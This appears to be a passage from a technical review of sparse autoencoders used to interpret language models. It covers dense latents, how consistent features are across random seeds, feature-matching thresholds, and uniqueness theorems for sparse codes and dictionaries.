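Many SAEs also have "dense" latents, which fire on a large share of tokens. These looked like failures of sparsity, and some researchers added penalties to remove them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether they are artifacts of training. They took an SAE for layer 25 of the language model Gemma 2 2B and found the subspace spanned by its dense latents (those that fire on more than 10% of tokens). When they deleted this subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE, it learned almost no dense latents. When they instead deleted the subspace spanned by an equal number of other latents, the new SAE learned dense latents as before.

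This shows that dense latents depend on a particular part of the activations, but not that the language model uses that part. For example, a large constant mean can make a latent fire on every input, and deleting the mean's direction would also remove that latent.

Experiments that change the model's activations give evidence that some dense latents have a function. Some dense latents lie mostly in directions that have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. When Sun and colleagues removed the information along some of these directions, the entropy of the predictions changed much more than it did for randomly chosen latents. The effect shrank when they froze the model's normalisation step, which divides the activations by their overall size. The model therefore seems to use these directions to adjust its confidence, because a larger component along them makes everything else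 smaller after normalisation. Other latents of this type had almost no effect.

Dense latents often come in pairs that point in opposite directions. An SAE's latents cannot be negative, so the SAE needs two to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Some pairs track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph. In the last layers, others raise or lower the probability of all tokens that begin with a particular letter.

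Sun and colleagues also found pairs whose meaning changes from text to text. In one document, a pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Adding one of the two directions to the activations moved the model's continuation towards the matching topic. A language model judged the results for the 11 most successful pairs. It found at most 5% unclear when it compared them with examples from the same text, but 53–80% unclear when the examples came from other texts. A researcher looking for one fixed meaning could easily dismiss these latents as noise.

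Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even when dense latents span a meaningful subspace, the individual latents may be as arbitrary as the axes of a VAE, because they are active together too often for sparsity to separate them.

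## Features that change with the random seed

A latent can depend on the seed even if it fires regularly and ends training far from its random start. When two SAEs are trained on the same activations from different initial weights, many features in one may have no close counterpart in the other. The overlap depends on the model, the training recipe and what counts as a counterpart, and published figures range from under 2% to over 90%.

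### Matching two dictionaries

Most comparisons use the cosine similarity between dictionary directions. Since every direction has length 1, the similarity of two directions is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.

The next step is to pair the features, either by nearest neighbour or one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm. The two methods can disagree when, for example, one run has two nearly identical features for percent signs and the other has only one. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both with the single feature, while the Hungarian algorithm has to give one of them an unrelated partner. This rarely matters in real SAEs. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried both methods, 97.8% of the features that matched under either matched under both.

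Far fewer latents may count as shared between seeds if their encoder vectors must also match. Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared only if its encoder vector and its dictionary direction lead to the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only the dictionary directions. In one SAE that Jedryszek and Crook trained on handwritten digits, 48% of the latents had a partner above 0.7 by dictionary direction alone, but under 2% met the stricter rule.

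Gerasimov and colleagues took the 0.7 threshold from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025). That study compared SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2 by adding features one at a time from an SAE with 1,536 latents to one with 768. Features with a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller SAE tended to reduce its reconstruction error, so they probably contributed something new. More similar features tended to increase the error, because the SAE then counted the same content twice. The 0.7 threshold is not universal, since Leask and colleagues chose 0.4 for SAEs trained on Gemma 2.

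Cosine similarity between features tracks similarity in meaning. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, paired the features of two SAEs, generated an explanation for each feature and had a language model rate how similar each pair's explanations were. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. Each average covers only 20 pairs, but the gap is large.

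### What a threshold of 0.7 lets through

In 768 dimensions, a similarity of 0.7 is far above chance. Among features confined to a few dimensions, however, chance matches are common.

Suppose that part of the activations varies within a plane and has no preferred direction there. An SAE could cover the plane with four features arranged as a cross, along the positive and negative halves of two perpendicular axes. It needs both halves because its latents cannot be negative. A second run could learn the same cross rotated by a random angle. At any angle, each arm of one cross lies within 45 degrees of an arm of the other, so the best cosine similarity is at least 0.707. Every feature therefore passes the threshold, even though the seed alone determined the axes. Hungarian matching gives the same result.

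In three dimensions, the cross has six arms, and a direction equally close to three of them has a similarity of only 0.577 to each. Some features can then fail to match, but most still do. The table gives the lowest possible value of the best similarity and the share of features that match after a random rotation.

| Dimensions | Lowest best similarity | Features that match at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
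| 2 | 0.707 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.577 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.500 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.316 | 16% |

A stricter threshold only partly solves the problem, because 57% of random rotations in the plane still pass at 0.9. The fact that a feature reappears often therefore doesn't prove that the data determine its exact direction, especially if it belongs to a small group of features that share a few dimensions.

### From two runs to ninety-six

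Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the outputs of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Under their strict matching rule, SAEs trained from two different seeds shared 42% of their latents. The similarities between paired latents formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of nearly unrelated pairs. On the much larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents, the overlap was 30%.

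They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine. About 35% of the latents in a given run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in another run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight, so the latents must differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. As runs were added, the decline in the share of unmatched latents was fitted better by a curve that levels off above zero than by one that falls to zero, but nine runs are too few to determine where it would level off.

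Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they estimated the probability of reappearance as the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The mean was about 0.75, so about 75% of the features in one run should reappear in another under this looser rule.

Most features reappeared in either nearly all of the other runs or almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its reappearance probability is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05, which here means at most 4 of the 95 other runs. In this setting, about half were stable and about a tenth were unstable.

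The same training on a GPT-2 with random weights produced a far smaller share of stable features, and unstable features dominated. The stable features in the real GPT-2 therefore probably reflect something the language model learned, since SAE training does not produce recurring features from just any activations.

### Why the figures differ so much

Differences in model and dictionary width do not explain the gap between 42% and 75%. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on a version of Pythia 160M, and 57% of the features at layer 7 were stable, more than the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found between just two runs. One likely reason is Gerasimov and colleagues' looser matching rule. Another is that their SAEs read the residual stream instead of the output of an MLP layer.

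Training settings also affect how much the latents overlap between seeds. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with more latents or a larger k, and more overlap with longer training. Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed the effects of k and training length, but their results for the number of latents were mixed. Increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 latents reduced the unstable share from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia.

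Song and colleagues show one way that extra width can reduce agreement, using synthetic data with 80 true features. SAEs with 160 latents recovered the true features well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but the average similarity between two such SAEs was only 0.77. With twice as many latents as true features, several latents can match the same feature about equally well, and each run learns a different set.

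The rule that keeps the code sparse has a large effect on how much the features change with the random seed. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. An L1 penalty increases the training loss in proportion to the sum of the latents' activation sizes.

| Type of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
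| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The L1 penalty probably helps because some rotations increase it. In the earlier portrait example, turning the axes by 45 degrees changed the code for a smile from (2, 0) to (1.41, 1.41), which raises the sum from 2 to 2.83. TopK does not penalize size as long as no more than k latents are active, so a larger k allows more arbitrary choices. The L1 version was more stable but had worse reconstruction. However, JumpReLU explained as much variance as TopK with k = 80 and had a third as many unstable features, so stability and good reconstruction do not always conflict.

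This difference helps to explain why earlier work found more agreement. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that ReLU SAEs trained on GPT-2 with an L1 penalty learned similar features across seeds, even though changing the seed also changed the training samples. The comparison used nearest-neighbour matching on the dictionary directions. Paulo and Belrose cite overlaps above 90% from such studies, and in their own tests on GPT-2 they also found more overlap with an L1 penalty than with TopK.

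Other SAEs in the same study were trained only to preserve the language model's predictions, without reconstructing the activations. They learned quite different features with different seeds. Many sets of directions apparently lead to the same predictions. The features agreed across seeds again when the loss also required the activations in later layers to match.

Song and colleagues report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M. This is the average absolute cosine similarity after Hungarian matching, not the share of features that recurred. The overlap was still high, with 83% of 16,383 pairs above a similarity of 0.58, although the share above 0.7 must be somewhat lower. The SAEs read the residual stream and had only 16,384 latents, half as many as those of Paulo and Belrose, and only their dictionary directions had to match. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that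 gave the highest consistency from a range they tried, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than a typical result.

They also found that TopK SAEs were more consistent than standard ReLU SAEs, which seems to contradict the table above. The averaging may explain this, because their standard SAEs had many latents that rarely fired, and these pulled the average down. In the TopK SAE, average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent. A comparison of two SAE types can therefore depend on how many rarely firing latents each contains.

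The lowest overlap comes from Jedryszek and Crook, who trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 70M. Fewer than 2% of features passed the strict rule across three seeds. With an L2 penalty on the squared weights, about 35% of the live features passed, but at k = 40 only 1,699 latents were still live. That makes about 590 recurring features, compared with fewer than 330 without the penalty. The number of recurring features therefore grew to at least about 1.8 times its original value, but much of the improvement in the percentage came from other latents dying. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they did not train one.

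### Whether more data would settle the features

A shortage of training data could also make runs disagree. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 2B. The third column counts the latents whose encoder vector and dictionary direction are matched to the same latent in the reference SAE, however low the similarity. The last column counts only those for which both similarities exceed 0.7. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a batch of tokens rather than for each token.

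| Type of SAE | Training tokens | Same partner | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction quality hardly changed over the same range. Ghosh and colleagues measured how much of the language model's predictive performance remains when the SAE's output replaces the real activations, on a scale where 1 is full recovery. Across their BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma, the average was 0.007 below the reference at 5 million tokens and 0.002 below it at 50 million. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same features.

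The strict figures depend heavily on the matching threshold. For a BatchTopK SAE on Qwen3-8B with 50 million tokens, 73% of latents matched at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7.

The experiment varies the amount of data but may not vary the seed. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched features have the same index in both SAEs. With thousands of latents, this would be very unlikely if the initial weights were independent, so the runs probably started from the same weights. If so, runs with different seeds would probably agree less. A latent that died early in both SAEs could even count as a perfect match, because both copies would have kept the same initial weights.

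It is also unclear whether data alone caused the improvement. Ghosh and colleagues say they used each selected activation once, in batches of 2,048, and kept the number of training steps the same for every budget. Both cannot be true when one budget has 100 times less data than another. If the smaller budgets also meant fewer updates, longer training may have caused part of the improvement.

Their theoretical result concerns an SAE trained on a random fraction of a dataset and another trained on all of it. As the dataset grows without limit, the two dictionaries become identical up to the order of the features, under four assumptions:

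- Both runs use the same architecture and minimise the same loss over the same population of activations.
- With enough data, the average loss on each sample is close to the population's average loss for every setting of the weights.
- Training gets ever closer to the lowest possible loss on its sample.
- All the settings with the lowest population loss have the same features, and any clearly different dictionary has a clearly higher loss.

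The first three assumptions imply that both runs come close to the lowest population loss, and the fourth implies that only one set of features achieves it. Both dictionaries therefore approach that set, and so they approach each other.

The last two assumptions are the doubtful ones. The third fails if Paulo and Belrose are right that training gets stuck in local optima, and the fourth fails if several dictionaries are equally good. More data might not help in either case. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training of their GPT-2 SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8%. The stable share was still rising slowly at that point, so longer training was still helping some features.

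### What unstable features respond to

The unstable features in GPT-2 respond mostly to spelling and punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues generated explanations for the features automatically and counted the words in them. "Substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of explanations for unstable features and 32.0% of those for stable ones. Typical unstable features fired on words that begin with "Tro" or surnames that begin with "Hart". Stable features included one for "no longer" and similar negations, and one for words that express uncertainty.

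Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the two groups matter by deleting features from the code and measuring how much worse the reconstruction and the language model's next-word predictions became. They deleted four unstable features for each stable one, which more than made up for the lower firing rate of unstable features. Deleting the unstable features still had little effect on either measure, while deleting the stable features had a much larger effect.

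These are averages over ordinary text, so a feature for one surname could be essential wherever that name appears and still have almost no effect on the average. The test shows that unstable features contribute little overall, so the training loss depends little on which version of them the model learns.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this another way, by weighting errors more heavily in the loss for directions where the activations vary little. The share of unstable features fell, but the SAE explained substantially less variance. The ordinary loss probably constrains features in those directions too weakly to determine them.

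In their last experiment, they pooled the features of several separately trained SAEs, dropped any that had a similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool, and ranked the rest by reappearance probability. They used the 16,384 highest-ranked features as the dictionary of a new SAE, which they tuned briefly on about 2 million tokens. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as a normal one and had far fewer unstable features. A dictionary of the lowest-ranked features did worse than one that started from random weights and had the same brief training.

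The pooled SAE also scored slightly better than a standard one on automatic interpretation (an average of 0.850 compared with 0.818), but slightly worse on two tests that intervene on features. The method needs several complete training runs, and Gerasimov and colleagues point out that it does not show how a single run could reach the same stability. The tuning also made some of the chosen features less reproducible again, which suggests that directions that rarely reappear are useful for reconstruction and are not pure noise.

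### Noise, a change of basis or a different split

Gerasimov and colleagues favour basis ambiguity over noise as the explanation for unstable features. Under basis ambiguity, each run describes the same region of the activation space with different axes, as in the rotated cross. If an unstable feature were noise, its direction would reflect little more than the chance details of one training run.

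The main evidence is that unstable features are concentrated in fewer dimensions than stable ones, and that these dimensions are similar across runs. In equal-sized sets of dictionary directions, the effective rank as a fraction of GPT-2's 768 dimensions was 0.59–0.65 for unstable features and 0.80–0.81 for stable ones. The leading directions of one run's unstable features accounted for the unstable features of other runs almost as well as for that run's own.

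This rules out completely random directions, but it is weaker evidence for a change of basis. An effective rank of 0.59–0.65 corresponds to about 450 to 500 dimensions, more than half of the space, and two runs could fill a region that large with largely unrelated features. Noise could also produce a shared region, because a latent fitted to a few accidental training examples would tend to point where activations commonly lie, and those directions are the same in every run.

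Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that many concepts correspond to curved shapes in activation space rather than single directions, which is a reason to expect basis ambiguity. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the days of the week form a loop. An SAE can cover such a shape with features that each respond to one stretch of it, and different runs may place the boundaries differently while describing the shape equally well. In the SAEs the researchers trained, a set of features covered the range of calendar years in this way. Some tracked the decade, while others fired on years ending in a particular digit. Reconstructing such a shape took many more features than it has dimensions.

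Bhalla and colleagues argue from this geometry that different seeds should produce different features. For the simplest shapes, though, the usual matching threshold would be too loose to detect the difference. If at least four features are evenly spaced around a flat ring, shifting them all by the same angle leaves each one within 45 degrees of an old one, so they all still match. Features that fail to match must have some other cause, such as uneven coverage or shapes that extend into more dimensions.

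Splitting is one reason features can change with the random seed. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination, and use only one for a blue square. The sparsity penalty favours the larger set, even though it carries no more information than the six features.

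Real features can be combinations too. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and German. Across the whole dictionary, such parts explained 55% of the variance of the directions.

Leask and colleagues varied the size of the dictionary, not the seed, but two runs with the same dictionary size could also split different concepts. The matching threshold does not detect the simplest case of this either. If the directions for blue and square are at right angles and contribute equally, their combination has a similarity of 0.707 to each and counts as a match for either. A combination of three such directions has a similarity of only 0.577 to each and does not count as a match.

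Paulo and Belrose doubt that a related problem, absorption, is the main cause of seed dependence. Absorption happens when a specific feature, such as one for the word "lion", takes over cases that belong to a general one, such as one for words that start with L. Absorption gets worse with longer training, but longer training made their runs agree more.

A dictionary may also have too few latents for everything it could represent, so each run omits different features. The spelling features fit this explanation well, because word beginnings far outnumber spare latents. In synthetic data with 800 true features and only 80 latents, Song and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.60 between runs. Unlike a change of basis, an omission means that the missing feature's content is absent from the other run.

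Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with different dictionary sizes and found a feature that the smaller one clearly missed. The SAE with 1,536 latents had a feature for the phrase "make sure", but the closest feature in the SAE with 768 had a similarity of only about 0.3. Where the "make sure" feature fired, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. Comparing errors in the same way between two seeds would help show whether an unmatched feature's content is missing from the other run or represented by different features.

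Gerasimov and colleagues tested basis ambiguity on synthetic data with known features. They created 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane, and summed eight of them to make each activation. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly. The latents for the other 20 had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the plane itself matched across runs better than chance.

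Even in this example, that probability is too low for the runs to have differed only in their choice of axes. If the latents in every run lay in the plane and included the four arms of a cross, all of them would pass the 0.7 threshold. Some latents must therefore have pointed partly out of the plane, or left parts of it uncovered.

The data also contained more information about the 20 features than the SAEs had extracted. Gerasimov and colleagues selected activations for which exactly one unstable latent was active, subtracted the other latents' contributions, and sorted the remainders into 20 clusters. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the SAE's own directions had been, so the seed dependence in this case came at least partly from how the SAEs were learning. The method requires knowing the number of true features, and putting the corrected directions back into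 the SAE did not improve its reconstructions.

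## When the data do fix a sparse code

Two SAEs trained on the same activations may learn different directions, or they may learn the same directions but combine them differently for the same input. Most of the overlap figures in the previous section concern the directions. But anyone who uses an SAE to identify which features are present in a sentence relies on the codes, so the codes have to be stable too.

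Long-standing theorems in signal processing guarantee a unique sparse code for each input under some conditions, and a unique dictionary under stricter ones.

### Three directions in a plane

Take a dictionary of three directions in a plane, each of length 1:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.6, 0.8).

Suppose that at most two latents may be active and the activation vector is (2, 1). Three codes reconstruct it exactly.

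| Active latents | Values | Sum of sizes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.25 and 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 2 and 3 | −1.67 and 3.33 | 5 |

An ordinary SAE cannot produce the last code, because its latents cannot be negative. The first two codes both have zero error and two active latents, so the TopK objective does not distinguish between them, although an L1 penalty would favour the second. Two SAEs could therefore have this same dictionary and still assign different features to the same input.

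With only one active latent, the ambiguity disappears. The vector (3, 4) is 5d₃, and neither of the other directions can produce it alone.

### Spark, coherence and isometry

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them with nonzero weights equals zero. It is 3 in the plane example. If the spark exceeds 2k, no vector has two different codes with at most k active latents. If z and z′ were two such codes, then D(z − z′) would be 0 and z − z′ would have at most 2k nonzero entries, so the spark would be at most 2k. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives the related rule that if a code has fewer than spark/2 active latents, no other code for the same vector has as few.

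A few directions can make a dictionary fail this condition. Random directions in 768 dimensions almost surely have a spark of 769, which allows k to be as high as 384, but any three directions in the same plane reduce the spark to 3 or less, whatever the rest of the dictionary looks like. In the synthetic data of Gerasimov and colleagues, 20 features shared a plane and each activation combined eight features, so the guarantee did not apply. A direction and its exact opposite reduce the spark to 2, although this does less harm in an ordinary SAE, where one cannot replace the other.

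The spark is also hard to compute, and it doesn't measure how close the directions are to being dependent. If d₃ stuck out of the plane by 0.001, the three directions would be independent, but the competing codes for (2, 1) would still reconstruct it almost equally well.

Mutual coherence μ is much easier to compute. It is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different directions, and codes with k active latents are unique if

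(2k − 1)μ < 1.

No set of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions can have a coherence below about 0.035, so the guarantee covers at most 14 active latents, while Gerasimov and colleagues used 64. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) gives the weaker condition (k − 1)μ < 1, but this condition is not sufficient. In the plane example, the coherence is 0.8, so k = 2 satisfies it, yet (2, 1) has several codes.

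The restricted isometry property deals with near misses. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z, so that the reconstruction is about as long as the code. If this holds with δ below 1 for all codes with up to 2k active latents, then codes with k active latents are unique. Small errors also do limited damage. Two codes that each reconstruct an input to within ε can differ by at most 2ε/√(1 − δ). The drawback is the number of cases to check. With 4,096 directions and k = 40, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 directions.

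### What it takes to fix the dictionary

These conditions apply to a known dictionary, but an SAE has to learn its own. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that every data point is an exact sum of at most k of m true directions, and that the spark of the true dictionary exceeds 2k. They prove that, with enough varied data, any dictionary of m directions that reconstructs every data point with k active latents is the true one, up to order, sign and scale.

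For k = 1, all data points from one feature lie on a line through the origin. The m available directions must cover m lines, so each line gets exactly one direction. For k = 2, data points with the same two active features fill a plane, and two planes that share a feature meet in that feature's line. These intersections fix the directions, so the data must contain features in many different combinations. If two features always occurred together, the data would determine their plane but not the axes within it.

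One version of the theorem needs k + 1 random data points for every possible set of k features, where k is the number active at a time. That is 135 points for 10 features with 2 active, and about 10⁹⁸ for 4,096 features with 40 active. A much smaller sample may well be enough, but no collection of text will contain every combination.

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the result to noisy data, and in part to learned dictionaries with more directions than the true one, as an SAE's dictionary likely has. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) applies the spark condition to classifiers. If the true latents are sparse enough, the part of a network's representation that the classifier uses still determines them, even when that part has fewer dimensions than there are latents. But recovering the latents requires knowing the matrix that maps them to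 the representation, and an SAE would have to learn that matrix.

All of these results describe solutions that reconstruct the data well. They do not say whether training will find one.

### One dictionary with two sets of codes

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) applies this theory to SAEs. Its first theorem extends the plane example to larger numbers of active latents and shows that even a perfectly stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. The theorem uses a dictionary in which two different pairs of directions span the same plane. For any encoder that works with this dictionary and makes some use of the plane, there is another that is just as sparse and meets the same limit on reconstruction error but activates different latents on some inputs.

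The theorem does not show that SAEs learn such dictionaries. All the directions in the constructed dictionary lie in a k-dimensional subspace, which would be strange for a real SAE. The second encoder can also be any continuous function, while a standard SAE's encoder has a much simpler form.

To get a positive result, Nelson and colleagues relax the isometry condition. A combination of features that never occurs cannot cause confusion in practice, so they take the active sets of two inputs, merge them, and require the isometry inequality only for merged sets that can arise this way. They call this the approximate restricted isometry property. Their main theorem compares two trained SAEs under these assumptions:

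- Both dictionaries satisfy the approximate isometry condition with some δ below 1.
- For every feature, there are two inputs whose active sets have only that feature in common.
- Among inputs with the same active set, the k values vary freely enough to fill a region of k-dimensional space.
- The activations have limited length, and both SAEs reconstruct every one of them to within a small error ε.

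The theorem then gives a single reordering, with some signs flipped, that nearly matches both the directions and the codes. The remaining differences shrink in proportion to ε.

The proof resembles the argument about intersecting planes. Each active set spans a flat patch. Low error forces the patches of the second SAE to lie close to those of the first, and the isometry condition keeps different patches from nearly coinciding. Where two patches share one feature, their intersection gives that feature's direction.

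After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and found that their original third assumption was too weak. The proof requires a varied batch of inputs that share an active set in both SAEs, but the original assumption guaranteed this only for the first SAE. The list above gives the corrected version. The Lean proof also showed that they did not need to assume that each code is the best possible for its active set. They proved the final bounds in Lean, but the step from the corrected assumption to the varied batch has a conventional written proof.

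### Three changes to the SAE

Nelson and colleagues first changed the standard TopK SAE by letting latents be negative and keeping the k largest in absolute value, a rule called AbsTopK that Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2025. One latent can then replace two opposite ones. They next added a penalty on departures from isometry.

The third change was a stronger encoder. A standard encoder computes each latent independently of the others, so it can activate latents that aren't needed when directions overlap. In the plane example, if each encoder vector equals its direction, the activation 2d₁ gives the third latent a value of 1.2 even though d₁ alone explains the activation. The new encoder runs for five steps and at each step adjusts the latents to account for those it has already activated.

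Nelson and colleagues measured code stability by pairing the features of two SAEs and comparing which latents were active for the same input. They defined overlap as the number of latents active in both codes divided by the number active in either. They also ran orthogonal matching pursuit, a solver that ignores the encoder and builds a code from the dictionary by adding one direction at a time. If the solver's codes agree across runs and the encoder's do not, the instability comes from the encoder.

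The table gives results for synthetic data with random true directions and for activations from Pythia 160M. Each SAE had 4,096 latents with 40 active. Each row adds one change to the row above.

| Data and SAE | Squared error | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap, encoder | Code overlap, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Synthetic, signed latents | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
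| Synthetic, isometry penalty | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Synthetic, stronger encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Pythia, TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Pythia, signed latents | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| Pythia, isometry penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Pythia, stronger encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

The second synthetic row is the clearest evidence that dictionaries can be stable when codes are not. The dictionaries nearly match and the solver gets nearly the same codes from them, but the encoders agree on only about 26 of 40 active latents. With the stronger encoder, they agree on almost all 40.

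However, part of the improvement on synthetic data comes from the choice of data. The true codes contained negative values, so an SAE with only positive latents would need two latents per true feature, or 8,192 in total, but it had 4,096. When latents can be negative, one per feature is enough.

On Pythia, signed latents raised the number of shared active latents from about 23 to 31 of 40, and the stronger encoder then lowered it to about 22. The effects also differed between models. On the vision model DINOv2, signed latents barely changed the overlap (0.519 to 0.524), and the isometry penalty, which had lowered the overlap on Pythia, raised it to 0.585. The stronger encoder then lowered it to 0.356.

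The overlap counts a barely active latent as much as a dominant one, which makes the last Pythia result look worse than it is. Nelson and colleagues also measured the distance between matched codes relative to their length, which was 0.49 for the TopK SAE, 0.21 with signed latents and 0.30 with the stronger encoder. So the SAE with the stronger encoder has slightly less overlap than the TopK SAE but much closer codes. Its runs probably agree on the large latents and disagree on the small ones near the cutoff, where Baker and Li found almost equal values.

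More stable SAEs were not clearly more useful. All four Pythia models scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on a test of how well single latents pick out known concepts. The TopK SAE did best on a test of removing an unwanted correlation by switching latents off.

### Why the guarantee does not reach real activations

The theorem requires a reconstruction error far below what SAEs achieve. The inputs in these experiments have length 1. With 40 active latents, the theorem's limit on ε is less than 0.7% of that length, even for a perfect isometry. The best Pythia SAE has a typical error of √0.148, or 38%. The limit is very conservative, since the synthetic SAE has nearly perfect agreement between runs with an error of about 3%. But the theorem gives no guarantee for real activations.

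It is also unclear whether the learned dictionaries satisfy the isometry condition. Nelson and colleagues say that they do, but they measure an average. For a set of directions, they compute the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products, which all equal 1 when the directions are at right angles, and average the squared deviations from 1. The condition, however, depends on the eigenvalue farthest from 1, and at least one eigenvalue is 0 if the directions are linearly dependent. One exact dependence among 80 directions adds only about 0.013 to the average. The averages measured on Pythia were 0.183 for the TopK SAE and 0.114 with the isometry penalty, both above the roughly 0.10 expected from 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, so they cannot rule out a dependent group.

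The solver's results suggest that something does go wrong on real activations. In a harder synthetic test with clustered true directions, the dictionaries of SAEs with signed latents had a similarity of 0.80, and the solver's codes overlapped by 0.68. On Pythia, the dictionaries were more similar, at 0.87, but the codes overlapped by only 0.40. Real activations may contain groups of nearly dependent features, or they may not be sparse sums of fixed directions at all. Also, 38% of an input's length is left unexplained, so many different choices for the last few latents could fit the input equally well.

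The assumption that codes vary freely may also fail. Nelson and colleagues consider it pathological for an SAE to use k latents for data with fewer than k degrees of freedom, but Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs used many more features than dimensions to cover curved shapes such as the range of calendar years. When several such features are active together, their values cannot vary independently, and their directions are probably nearly linearly dependent too.

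Nelson and colleagues blame the remaining instability mostly on optimisation, because the stronger encoder reconstructs better but gives less consistent results. That is plausible, but a more flexible encoder could also be using a real ambiguity in the dictionary. Better training would fix instability caused by optimisation, but not instability caused by that ambiguity.

### Archetypal SAEs and the shared starting point

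Two runs with the same seed will learn perfectly matching features, but the match is no evidence that the data determine them. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) distinguishes stability, which is agreement between two runs at the end of training, from stabilisation, which is the convergence of runs that started from different points. Only stabilisation indicates that the data and the loss together favour one answer. Agreement can also come from a convention, a choice that the researcher makes once and applies to every run.

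Archetypal SAEs show how hard it can be to tell the two apart. To keep directions from drifting away from the data, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, grouped the activations into 32,000 clusters with k-means and required every direction to be a weighted average of the cluster centres, with positive weights that sum to 1. A relaxed version allows a small deviation from this average. On DINOv2, with 2,000 directions, the relaxed version reached an average similarity between runs of 0.927, compared with 0.542 for a TopK SAE, and explained almost the same share of the variance (89.3%, compared with 89.5% for the TopK SAE).

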